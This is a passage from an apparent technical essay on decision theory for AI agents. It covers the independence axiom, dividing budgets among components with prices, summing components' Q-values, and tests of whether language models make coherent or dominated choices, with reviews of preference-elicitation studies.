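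The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) traces the general argument to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, which holds that an agent must satisfy independence if it has dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Consequentialism here means that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. The post accepts the result but rejects consequentialism. An agent that carries out its plan can't be led into the second trade.

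Under resolute choice, a theory Edward McClennen developed in 1990, an agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree and then follows it without re-evaluating. In the example, the agent buys the toss and refuses the second trade, so it gets (4.5, 4.5) on average.

A sophisticated agent instead predicts what it will later prefer and plans accordingly. It refuses the toss because it foresees that it would end up with (3,3). The post originally described this as another way to escape money pumps, but it now includes a correction prompted by an objection from Elliott Thornley. Suppose the sophisticated agent already holds the original toss, worth 5, and knows that it will be able to swap the result for (3,3). It expects to make that swap, so it accepts (3.5,3.5) now. It gives up 1.5 points on each value to avoid a trade that it could have refused later.

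### Whether resolute choice is an answer

One commenter, drawing on a book by Gustafsson, argues that resolute choice also has a flaw. After heads, the resolute agent either refuses (3,3) despite preferring it, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences and so no longer defends the original ones. The author replies that the agent's preference was always about the whole plan and never changed. Another commenter thinks it is inconsistent to worry about losing money to a trader while accepting an agent that knowingly takes the worse of two options.

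A developer can program a system to keep to its plan, so it doesn't need willpower as a person would. But keeping to the plan is still hard to justify. If the two scores are people's welfare, the person with −0.5 will ask why the system refused 3 for everybody, and the answer is that the coin could have landed the other way. That may satisfy someone who agreed to the toss beforehand, but not someone who learned about it afterwards.

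The choices of Pitis's agent also depend on its past, since it works on the second day only because it remembers playing on the first. But at each point it ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom.

The post's main case for dropping the axiom comes from ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by their long-run growth. Suppose a bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Average wealth rises by 5% per round, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a gambler who keeps staking everything will almost certainly be ruined. The post also uses this against Armstrong's argument about many bets, which assumes that gains add up instead of multiplying.

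However, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth also refuses to stake everything on this bet, and it satisfies independence. The author replies that an agent following ergodicity economics is risk-neutral when gains add and uses the logarithm only when they multiply, so the two agents sometimes differ. This is true, but a large additive bet can also ruin a risk-neutral agent, so it is doubtful that the difference is an advantage. The example shows that designers should consider how gains combine over time, which they can do without giving up the independence axiom.

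The post's other argument is about updateless decision theory. The post quotes a 2022 comment in which Scott Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it has ruled them out. An updateless agent keeps caring about them, for example when it accepts a loss after a coin lands heads because of what its policy achieves when the coin lands tails.

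Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that the theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. In 2009 he had pointed out that uncertainty about one's place in the world doesn't satisfy the axiom, and Vladimir Nesov had noted that the same holds for more general kinds of uncertainty. Two months later, Wei Dai's description of the theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts. He had meant this as a placeholder, and as far as he knows nobody has found the right replacement.

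Whether the absent-minded driver satisfies independence depends on what we count as an option. If we apply the axiom to whole policies, he does. Independence forbids a lottery between two options from being better than both. Randomising at each intersection is better than always exiting or always continuing, but it is a third policy, not a lottery between those two. A lottery between them would mean tossing a coin once in the bar to decide which to follow, and that is never better than always continuing.

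## Letting separate components decide again

Thirty tasks with two versions each can combine in more than a billion ways, so a system that compares whole plans soon runs out of time. If the tasks share only a budget, a coordinator can instead put a price on each unit of the budget and let a separate component decide each task.

### A price for a shared budget

Suppose an assistant has 9 minutes of computing time for three tasks whose values add up. Each task has a quick version that takes 2 minutes and a thorough version that takes 5. The last two columns subtract 1 point for each minute used.

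| Task | Cheap | Thorough | Cheap, minus price | Thorough, minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If the third task arrives first and its component takes the best version, it uses 5 minutes for a value of 6. The remaining 4 minutes are enough for two cheap versions, so the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. If each component instead subtracts the price before choosing, they pick thorough, cheap and cheap. These versions take exactly 9 minutes and are worth 10 + 4 + 5 = 19. The price only guides the choices, so we don't subtract it from the total.

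To see why no affordable plan is better, let U and C be the total value and cost of the versions picked at price p, and U' and C' those of any other plan. Each component picked the version with the highest value minus p times its cost. Adding this up over the components gives U − pC ≥ U' − pC', or

U' ≤ U + p(C' − C).

A plan within the budget B has C' ≤ B, so it can be better than the components' plan by at most p(B − C), the price times the unspent budget. This bound is zero if the components use the whole budget.

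The proof works for values of any shape, as long as values and costs add up across tasks. Hugh Everett's 1963 article *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* therefore calls the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is correct.

The coordinator can find the price by trial and error. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) gives a simple rule in which the coordinator multiplies the amount by which requests exceed the budget by a small step, adds the result to the old price, and never lets the price fall below zero. With a step of 0.1 and a starting price of 0, all three components request the thorough version. Their requests total 15 minutes, 6 over budget, so the price rises to 0.6. The third component then switches to the quicker version and requests fall to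 12 minutes, so the price rises to 0.9. At that price the second component switches too, and requests match the budget. Because a higher price never increases total requests, the coordinator can also use bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a price that is too low and one that is too high.

During the search for a price, the combined requests can exceed the time budget, so components shouldn't start using time until the price settles. If they can't wait, the coordinator can instead divide the budget into shares, which never add up to more than the total. Each component reports how much a little more time would be worth to it, and the coordinator moves time to wherever it is worth most. Boyd and colleagues warn that decentralised methods can be much slower than solving the whole problem centrally, though these methods let subsystems coordinate through a simple protocol.

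### When a price isn't enough

Prices can fail when choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose a system has 10 hours for three optional repairs. One takes 6 hours and is worth 12 points, and the other two take 5 hours and are worth 9 points each. The best plan is to do the two shorter repairs, for a total of 18 points. But the long repair is worth 2 points per hour and the others only 1.8, so any price low enough for the short repairs is also low enough for the long one. If the price is below 1.8 points per hour, the components request 16 hours in total. If it is between 1.8 and 2, they request only the 6 hours for the long repair.

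If we plot every plan's cost against its value, a price can single out only plans at the corners of the upper boundary around the points. The two short repairs lie just below that boundary. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* also uses the corners, or extreme points, of a convex set to describe this limit for yes-or-no choices.

The bound on the loss shows whether it is worth searching for a better plan. At a price of 1.8 per hour, doing only the long repair leaves 4 hours unspent, so the best plan could be worth up to 7.2 more. That is a large potential loss here, and with only three repairs the system can check every combination. With a thousand small repairs, the coordinator could approve them in order of value per hour, highest first, until the next one doesn't fit. The loss would be less than the value of the repair that didn't fit.

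Identical copies of a program cause a similar problem because they respond to a price in the same way. If ten copies each want an hour worth 3 points to them, and only five hours are available, all ten request an hour at any price below 3 and none do at any price above 3. The coordinator has to set the price at 3 and choose five copies, for example by lottery.

Interacting results are a more basic problem, because a component can't calculate the value of its choice without knowing the other choices. Boyd and colleagues have a way to make two components agree on a shared variable. One component receives a payment for increasing the variable, and the other pays the same amount. For the flight and hotel, this could mean paying the flight component to choose Saturday and charging the hotel component for doing so. But neither component prefers a day, so any positive price leads to a Saturday flight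 and a Friday hotel, and a negative price does the reverse. At zero, both components are indifferent and may still choose different days, so no price guarantees that the days match.

It is better to fix the day first, as Boyd and colleagues do in their other main method. Suppose there are ten flights and ten hotels on each of two days, and that once the days match, the total quality is the flight's quality plus the hotel's. For each day, one component finds the best flight and the other finds the best hotel, and the coordinator compares the two days' totals. This takes 40 evaluations instead of 400. The method works well when the components share only a few variables.

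### Components that share one action

In some systems, the components share a single action, such as a robot's next move, but each knows only its own part of the reward. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed a simple design for this case. Each component estimates every action's Q-value, which is the discounted total reward it expects if the system takes that action now and then follows some policy. An arbiter adds up the components' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

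Adding up the components' values for each action is better than asking each component to recommend an action. Suppose one component values left, middle and right at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. The first would recommend left and the second right, but middle has the highest sum, 18.

Adding Q-values is correct if all the components assume the same policy and use the same discount factor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that if each step's reward is a weighted sum of component rewards, a fixed policy's overall Q-value is the same weighted sum of component Q-values, because expectation is linear. A developer can therefore re-evaluate the same policy with new weights without retraining the components' predictions.

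### The mistaken assumption of future control

The sum is wrong if each component's value is calculated as though that component will control the later actions. Suppose going left gives one component a reward of 10, going right gives the other 10, and either move ends the run. The system can also wait, which gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | First component | Second component | Sum |
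|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 |

The first component's value for waiting is based on going left afterward, and the second's is based on going right. Waiting would be worth 18 only if the system could do both. The arbiter chooses to wait, has the same table at the next step, and so waits forever, earning a total reward of zero.

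*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor. With two rewards r₁ and r₂ and a discount factor γ, the system gets stuck whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than either reward alone. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because waiting looks strictly better. In Pitis's example of work and play, the agent procrastinated because its objectives had different discount factors. Here the discount factors are the same, and the system gets stuck because the components' predictions are false.

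Components make this mistake if they use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the learner will take its own best action at the next step. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the system actually takes next. Suppose both components use Sarsa and start with a value of 9 for waiting, and each update fully replaces the old value. While the arbiter keeps waiting, each value falls to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, then to 7.29, and so on. After six updates the sum is about 9.6, less than the 10 for moving, so the system goes left or right. If it will go left after waiting, the correct values of waiting are 9 for the first component and 0 for the second.

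Russell and Zimdars found that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if every component learns with Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related result. If every component observes the full state and uses the arbiter's best next action in its update, the components' updates add up to exactly the update that Q-learning would make for a single agent with the total reward, so together they learn what that agent would learn. In ordinary Sarsa, the next action is sometimes random, for exploration, so the developer also has to reduce exploration over time.

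### When components see only part of the situation

Requiring every component to observe everything greatly increases how much each one has to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. There are 25³ = 15,625 possible arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, but a component that ignores either the food or the wolf has only 625 to learn. Russell and Zimdars also point out that components can sometimes use much smaller state and action spaces. But a food component that ignores the wolf can't predict when the arbiter will turn away from the food because of the wolf.

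Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gets 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two ghosts. The full game has about 10²⁸ states. The researchers gave each fruit a component that sees only the player's position, and each ghost a component that sees the player and that ghost. They compared three assumptions about later actions:

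- Each component assumes that it will control them. This gave the best scores with a discount factor of 0.4 but very poor ones with 0.9. For example, a player next to a wall and equally far from three fruits can bump into the wall forever.
- Each component assumes that they will be random. The system then can't get stuck in this way, but it is too cautious near the ghosts, because a random player might walk into one.
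- Each component learns from the arbiter's choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, this scored nearly as well as the best system.

The low discount factor avoids the attractors by making the system short-sighted. That does little harm in Pac-Boy, where heading for the nearest fruit is a decent strategy. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted components could no longer detect distant fruits. Learning from the arbiter's choices then worked better, even with noise of 100 times the variance. This method is not guaranteed to converge when components see only part of the state, so a developer should test it in the system where it will run.

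A mixed design, in which the ghost components assumed they were in control and the fruit components learned from the arbiter, also did very well with a high discount factor. Ghosts only repel the player, so their components never compete to reach different goals.

Adding Q-values also requires the components' rewards to be on comparable scales. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf component's rewards by 10, the summing design performed worse. They propose an arbiter that has its own reward for the rabbit's overall success and learns which component to follow in each state. The arbiter's performance didn't fall after the same change. But a designer has to write the overall reward, and the arbiter can only follow one component at a time. It would never choose the middle action in the earlier example, because neither component ranks that action first.

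### Budgets for learning systems and language models

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping an average cost within a limit. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight during training, as in the three-task example. The courier robot from the previous section shows a weakness of this approach. If each point of safety has weight p, the robot's fast route is worth 10 − p, its slow route 5 and staying parked p. The robot takes the fast route when p is below 5 and stays parked when p is above 5. As p moves around 5, training can swing between the two. Their average meets the safety limit, but half the trips are unsafe. If every trip has to be safe, the designer should forbid the fast route instead of penalizing it.

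Language-model agents also have limited tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), money and time. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses a price to divide a money budget among a coding system's planning, task-splitting, code-writing and refining phases. A language model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential quality. *ZEBRA* then fits a curve a(1 − e^(−bx)) to each phase, where x is the money spent, a is the highest quality the phase can contribute and b is how quickly quality approaches a.

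At price p, a phase receives money until spending more would add less than p per unit. It therefore gets (1/b) ln(ab/p), or nothing if ab is below p. For example, if money is in cents and the price is 0.4, a phase with a = 0.8 and b = 2 gets ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69 cents, while one with a = 0.3 and b = 1 gets nothing. The system finds the price by bisection.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tried multiplying the phases' qualities, since one bad phase can ruin the result. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a price still works even though the phases interact. The flight and hotel have no such transformation.

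Both versions were tested on 150 programming tasks, with 15 runs for each task and setting, and compared with a language model that divided the budget itself.

| Budget, as a share of normal spending | Sum | Product | Language model divides the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 94.3% |

The percentages are average scores relative to those of the same system without a budget. When the language model received the fitted curves but had to divide the money itself, it scored about 4 points lower than the product version with the solver, so explicit calculation seems to help in addition to the estimates.

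The advantage over simpler rules is less clear. Dividing the budget in proportion to each phase's normal spending did about as well as the sum version and only slightly worse than the product version, though a developer has to measure normal spending first. On a question-answering system with three phases, the sum version did no better than equal shares. Estimating the curves also used about a third of the smaller budget, which the table doesn't count. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen deducted this from the budget, their method still beat the language model's division at 80%, but its advantage on the question-answering tasks was no longer significant at 50%. The main experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old, but the ranking stayed the same when newer open-weight models did the estimating.

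Hamri and Talgam-Cohen cite a 2016 precursor by Boutilier and Lu, who divided a budget among independent sequential decision problems by choosing one option from a menu for each problem. The three tasks, each with a thorough version and one that uses less of the budget, have the same structure.

Limits on time and money can also be combined into a single token budget. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets the budget at the smaller of the number of tokens the agents can generate in time and the number they can afford. If they have 60 seconds at 50 tokens per second and enough money for 5,000 tokens, the budget is 3,000. The workflow's reliability is the product of the agents' reliabilities. The budget is best divided when an extra token would add the same amount to the logarithm of reliability for every agent that receives any tokens.

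These methods fix the division before work starts, but an agent may only discover halfway through that a task is harder than expected. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats paid tool use as a sequence of decisions under a strict budget, since each tool call has a price and an uncertain result. A call worth buying with $10 left may be too risky with $1 left, so the agent has to consider its remaining budget each time.

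Two other projects have agents track their token use. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent sees its remaining token balance after each step and has to state how many tokens the next step will use. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents have to estimate a range for the tokens they still need, or answer "impossible" if they can't finish within the limit. If such estimates are accurate, a coordinator could stop tasks that can't be finished within their limits and give their remaining tokens to other tasks.

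### Choosing between a price, a message and a joint decision

A price works best when many components use small amounts of the same resource. A message is better when one component needs a fact or estimate from another. Suppose a machine has one of two equally likely faults, the right repair is worth 10, and running a diagnostic test subtracts 1 from the total. The repair component can report that its task is worth 10 with the diagnosis and 5 without it. The diagnostic component then runs the test, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 5.

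| Link | Method | What the components exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, many small purchases | Price | The price and the amounts requested |
| Shared budget, a few large purchases | Joint decision | The value and cost of each option |
| One action serves several rewards | Message | Each action's Q-value under the arbiter's policy |
| Earlier choice changes later options or information | Message | The later task's value after each possible earlier result |
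| Results interact through a few shared details | Joint decision about those details, then separate choices | The best value available for each setting of the details |
| Results interact in many ways | Joint decision | The value of each combination |
| Copies of one program | Joint decision about their policy | Nothing while running, if the policy needs no coordination |

Many systems need more than one of these methods. An assistant that books trips for a whole company can set each trip's dates jointly, let separate components find the flights and hotels, and use a price to divide the travel budget among the trips.

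## Checking a working system for incoherent choices

Even if a designer chooses a suitable utility function and divides the work sensibly, the finished system may still choose badly. The risk is greatest when a language model makes the decisions, because nobody has written down its utility function. A tester then has to examine the model's choices, and can start with six tests.

| Test | What to present | What to record | What counts as failure |
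|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and joint | Two decisions in separate conversations, then one choice among all their combinations | How often the system picks each combination | The separate choices form a different combination from the one it reliably picks jointly |
| Dominated pair | Two gambles in one message, with a note that the results add up | Both choices in each run | A pair of choices that another available pair dominates |
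| Reversed order | The same options with positions and labels swapped, and the same decisions in reverse order | The option, not its letter | The choice follows the position or the letter |
| Number of copies | The same task with different numbers of copies receiving it | The answer for each number, and the joint result when the copies run | The answer departs from the best common policy |
| Shifted rewards | The same task with a constant added to every reward | The choices and the length of the run | The choices change although the number of decisions is fixed, or the system stretches or shortens a run although its goal is the same |
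| Irrelevant decision | The two decisions plus a third that can't affect them | The choices in the original two | Either choice changes |

In the separate-and-joint test, both formats should state that the other decision exists and how the results combine. Otherwise, an assistant that books a Friday flight and a Saturday hotel may only have lacked information. It also helps to put both decisions in one message as two questions. If the system does badly only in separate conversations, its components probably need to share more information. If it also does badly when both questions are in one message, but chooses well from a list of combinations, it is evaluating narrowly.

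A tester can easily construct a dominated pair by offering two choices, one between a sure gain of g and a chance p of gaining G, and the other between a sure loss of L and a chance 1 − p of losing G. If g + L is less than G, the sure gain with the risky loss is worse than the risky gain with the sure loss by G − g − L, in both the good and the bad outcome. The amounts should be new, because Tversky and Kahneman's problem is probably in a language model's training data. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) altered classic gambles for a similar reason in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

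A risk-neutral system never picks the dominated pair, however narrowly it evaluates, so passing the test doesn't prove that it considers the decisions together. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) works out which preferences always lead to the same choices under narrow and broad evaluation. The tester can avoid those preferences by giving the system an objective for which the choices differ. Suppose the system has to reach 100 points in total over two decisions, each between a sure 50 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Taking the sure points twice always succeeds, but a system that tries to reach 100 in each decision gambles twice and succeeds only 75% of the time.

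Psy-Kosh's game with the charity works well for varying the number of copies, because "no" is the better policy whether tails creates two deciders or nine. A system that gives every copy full credit values "yes" at (1,000n + 100)/(n + 1) dollars when tails creates n deciders. This exceeds the $700 from "no" when n is above two, so the system switches from "no" to "yes" as n rises.

Adding a constant to every monetary payoff can legitimately change a risk-averse system's choices, because it makes the system richer. To avoid this, the tester can subtract the same amount from the starting balance, which leaves every final total unchanged. The irrelevant decision should also carry no risk of its own, so the tester could use a choice of font for the report but not an extra gamble.

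### Separating a pattern from chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one bad pair of choices means little. Suppose an assistant that manages a project faces two decisions about working time:

- save 90 minutes for certain (A), or have a 20% chance of saving 500 (B);
- lose 400 minutes for certain (C), or have an 80% chance of losing 500 (D).

A and D together give a 20% chance of gaining 90 minutes and an 80% chance of losing 410. B and C give the same chances of gaining 100 and losing 400, so they are 10 minutes better either way. The tester writes 20 versions of the problem and runs each one ten times in each format. Suppose these are the results:

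| Format | A and D | A and C | B and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, paired at random | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Two questions in one message | 41% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| One choice among four combinations | 3% | 5% | 32% | 60% |

Random errors can't explain the middle row. If the system preferred B and C but made a random error on one question in ten, it would choose B and C in 81% of runs and A and D in 1%. The bottom row shows that the system rarely picks the dominated pair when it can see the totals.

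The difference between 41% and 3% is 38 percentage points. If all 200 runs in each format were independent, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 3.7 points. But ten runs of one version tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3, to 8.6 points. The difference is still more than four times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

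Testing more versions of a question is therefore more useful than rerunning the same one, especially at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses four wordings for each set of items, shows every pair equally often in both orders, and replaces the option labels with random letters. A tester who makes many comparisons should also repeat the apparent failures with fresh wordings, since about one comparison in twenty will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

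### What pairwise choices can show

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They generally asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders.

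They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the chance is Φ(0.71), or about 76%. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices. Larger language models fitted this description better, and for the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

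The formula assumes that the two draws are independent, but a prompt that makes money seem attractive could raise the utility of two cash prizes together. If the draws in the example had a correlation of 0.9, their difference would have a variance of 0.2 instead of 2, and the same means would give a 99% chance of preferring the outcome with the higher mean. Fitting those choices as if the draws were independent with variances of 1 would put the means 3.2 apart instead of 1. The assumption is only about random variation in the draws, so it doesn't affect whether one outcome is worth more alongside another.

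Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that values add across decisions. If we treated the booking assistant's four possible trips as four outcomes, the Thurstonian model could give the matching trips a high mean and the others a low one. It would then predict every comparison correctly, even though no sum of values for the separate decisions fits these trips. When the outcomes are single items, the language model always chooses between them, so its choices never show how much it would value having both.

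Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities models gave to lotteries with the expected utilities of the prizes, and found that the gap shrank as models became more capable. This is evidence that models average utilities over chance outcomes, but not that they add utilities across decisions. To test for adding, a tester could use the earlier coin-toss comparison, with one toss between "a kayak and a paddle" and "neither", and the other between "only a kayak" and "only a paddle".

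One result in *Utility Engineering* bears on sums. When the outcomes were amounts of one good, such as lives saved in a given country, a curve of the form a ln(N) + b often fitted the utilities closely. Suppose two decisions can each save 10 or 100 lives. The interaction term is then a(ln 20 + ln 200 − 2 ln 110), or about −1.1a, while the utilities span only 2.3a. The decisions are strong substitutes, so adding separate scores for them would be badly wrong. However, the utility scale is inferred from how reliably a model chooses between outcomes. If a model distinguishes 100 lives from 200 as reliably as 1 from 2, the fit could produce a logarithm even if the model does not value each additional life less.

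### Replications and criticisms

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the pairwise method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the utilities didn't carry over to other behaviour. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. Judges that didn't know the promised outcome preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

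The models could have done better work, since texts written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no sponsor. So a designer shouldn't assume that utilities measured in one kind of decision will guide another, even if those utilities add up.

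*Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option improves. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome. The study used 100 ladders of seven statements, each better than the one before, and compared every statement with 30 statements outside its ladder. Across 16 model configurations, models picked the better of two statements on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But only 59.5% of the win-rate curves against outside statements rose or held steady at every step up the ladder.

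Reasoning before answering raised this share from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4, and from 25.3% to 58.2% for its smallest variant, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found.

A single small dip makes a curve fail this measure of coherence, so sampling noise alone can make a slowly rising curve fail. But a completely flat curve passes, even if the model's choices don't respond to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passing curves, 80.1%, but the lowest share with a statistically clear trend, 58%. A tester should therefore report the size of each reversal as well as whether one occurred.

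Forced choices may also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated part of the work on how models value people from different countries. A four-point scale without a neutral answer produced a clear ranking of countries, but scales with one gave very different results. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, 48.2% to 100% of stated preferences were "equal preference" or "depends" when the models could give those answers.

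Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick the same letter when the two options are swapped. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option came first, but it always picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved the fit. Order effects may not always have this cause, however. *GYROval* (2026) cites a finding that 43 models favoured the letter "A" even when the order was random, and notes that telling models about the randomisation doesn't remove such biases.

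### Framing, nudges and risk

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a choice whose outcome depends on what others choose. In one wording, anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half pick B. In the other, anyone who picks B dies if more than half pick A, and everyone survives if more than half pick B. Each model answered each version 20 times, without memory and without contact with the other models. They picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

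The two prompts are nearly equivalent, though the second doesn't cover an exact tie. Neither answer is wrong as a policy, because nobody dies if everyone picks A or everyone picks B. People can die only when some pick A and others pick B. If we count the 1,640 answers to the first wording as one population's votes, the 70 people who picked B die. With the second wording, everyone survives. But if half the population sees each wording, only 36.5% pick B, and all 1,198 of them die. A developer who tests each prompt separately would miss this larger death toll.

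That calculation goes beyond what Wang and Zhang tested. They used one pair of prompts, and at a temperature of 0.1 the 20 answers from one model aren't independent evidence. Each model also made a single choice, so the study can't show how a model treats two linked decisions of its own.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh instead studied a sequence of choices. Eight models played a game in which each basket holds hidden numbers of prizes. In most versions, a player can reveal numbers for 2 points each before picking a basket, so earlier choices determine the information available later. Random play earns 150 points, people earned about 161, and the best play earns about 184. GPT-4o Mini revealed many numbers and earned 143 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed almost none and earned 146.5.

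Some games offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. In those games, four of the models earned the same average, 179.54 points, which suggests that they accepted the default every time. This raised their earnings because the default was usually a good basket, but a seller who set the default could exploit the habit. The game shows that models can misjudge what information is worth. It can't show whether narrow evaluation is the cause, since a model could add up all the costs correctly and still expect too much from the next number. The models are also old, so the figures shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

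Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether results were described as gains or losses, and what explanation they asked for. Reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoff. The best-known reasoning models had a correlation with a perfect maximiser of between 0.86 and 1, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models. Order and framing had little effect on reasoning models but often changed the choices of conversational ones. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two types.

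Nearly risk-neutral models should do well on dominated pairs of gambles, whether or not they consider both decisions. The study didn't test this, because it presented each gamble on its own. To check whether a reasoning model considers both decisions, a tester should give it a nonlinear objective, such as the target of 100 points.

### Tests that are still missing

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no direct test of narrow evaluation, dominated pairs of decisions or additivity over bundles in language models, though a larger set of experiments may include one. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes its set of experiments, originally designed for people, as the most comprehensive so far. It found that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do. If this also holds for pairs of gambles, newer models might choose dominated pairs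 more often. However, the results of Ge and colleagues suggest that reasoning models would rarely do so.

Several studies come close:

- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that GPT's budget choices were largely consistent with maximising some utility function. That function need not be a sum.
- Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, had models divide 24 hours between work, leisure, sleep and other activities. They fitted a sum of logarithms to the answers, so they assumed additivity instead of testing it.
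- *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) reports that a model's value for a bundle rose with each added item. This is what we would expect from complements and mild substitutes as well as from a sum.
- *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares a direct estimate of the difference between two offers with the sum of estimates along a path of other offers. This checks whether one scale is consistent, not whether the values of two items add up when someone has both.

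Testers could adapt designs from experiments on people. In a shopping task in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), the researchers set the utility function, so there is no doubt about what the chooser should want. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that ways of grouping decisions other than in pairs can also conflict with dominance, so a system that handles every pair well may still fail with three decisions.

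### When a failed test is not an error

A system may have a good reason to choose differently in two formats. The joint format may contain information that the separate ones lack, or an instruction such as "never risk the user's money" may apply to each purchase separately. The tester can check for these reasons by adding that information to every format or by removing the instruction. If the difference disappears, the problem is in the prompt or in how components share information.

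Most forced choices also have no correct answer, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiments. Preferring a kayak to a horse, for example, can't be a mistake by itself. Dominated results are therefore the best evidence of error, provided the system wants more of what the test counts.

Incomplete preferences are harder to recognise, because a system that can't compare two options may choose between them as arbitrarily as one that finds them equally good. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and a car, raising the money to $3,100 should make it choose the money whichever option came first. If it still picked "A" in both orders at every amount from $2,000 to $8,000, it would more plausibly lack a settled way to compare the money with the car. The published amounts of $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 are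 too far apart to show which is the case.

Incomplete preferences can justify arbitrary choices, but not every sequence of them. Suppose a system can't compare a car with either $3,000 or $3,100. It could swap $3,100 for the car, and later swap the car for $3,000. Each swap is permissible alone, but together they lose the system $100. The tester should offer such sequences and check whether the system takes its earlier choices into account.

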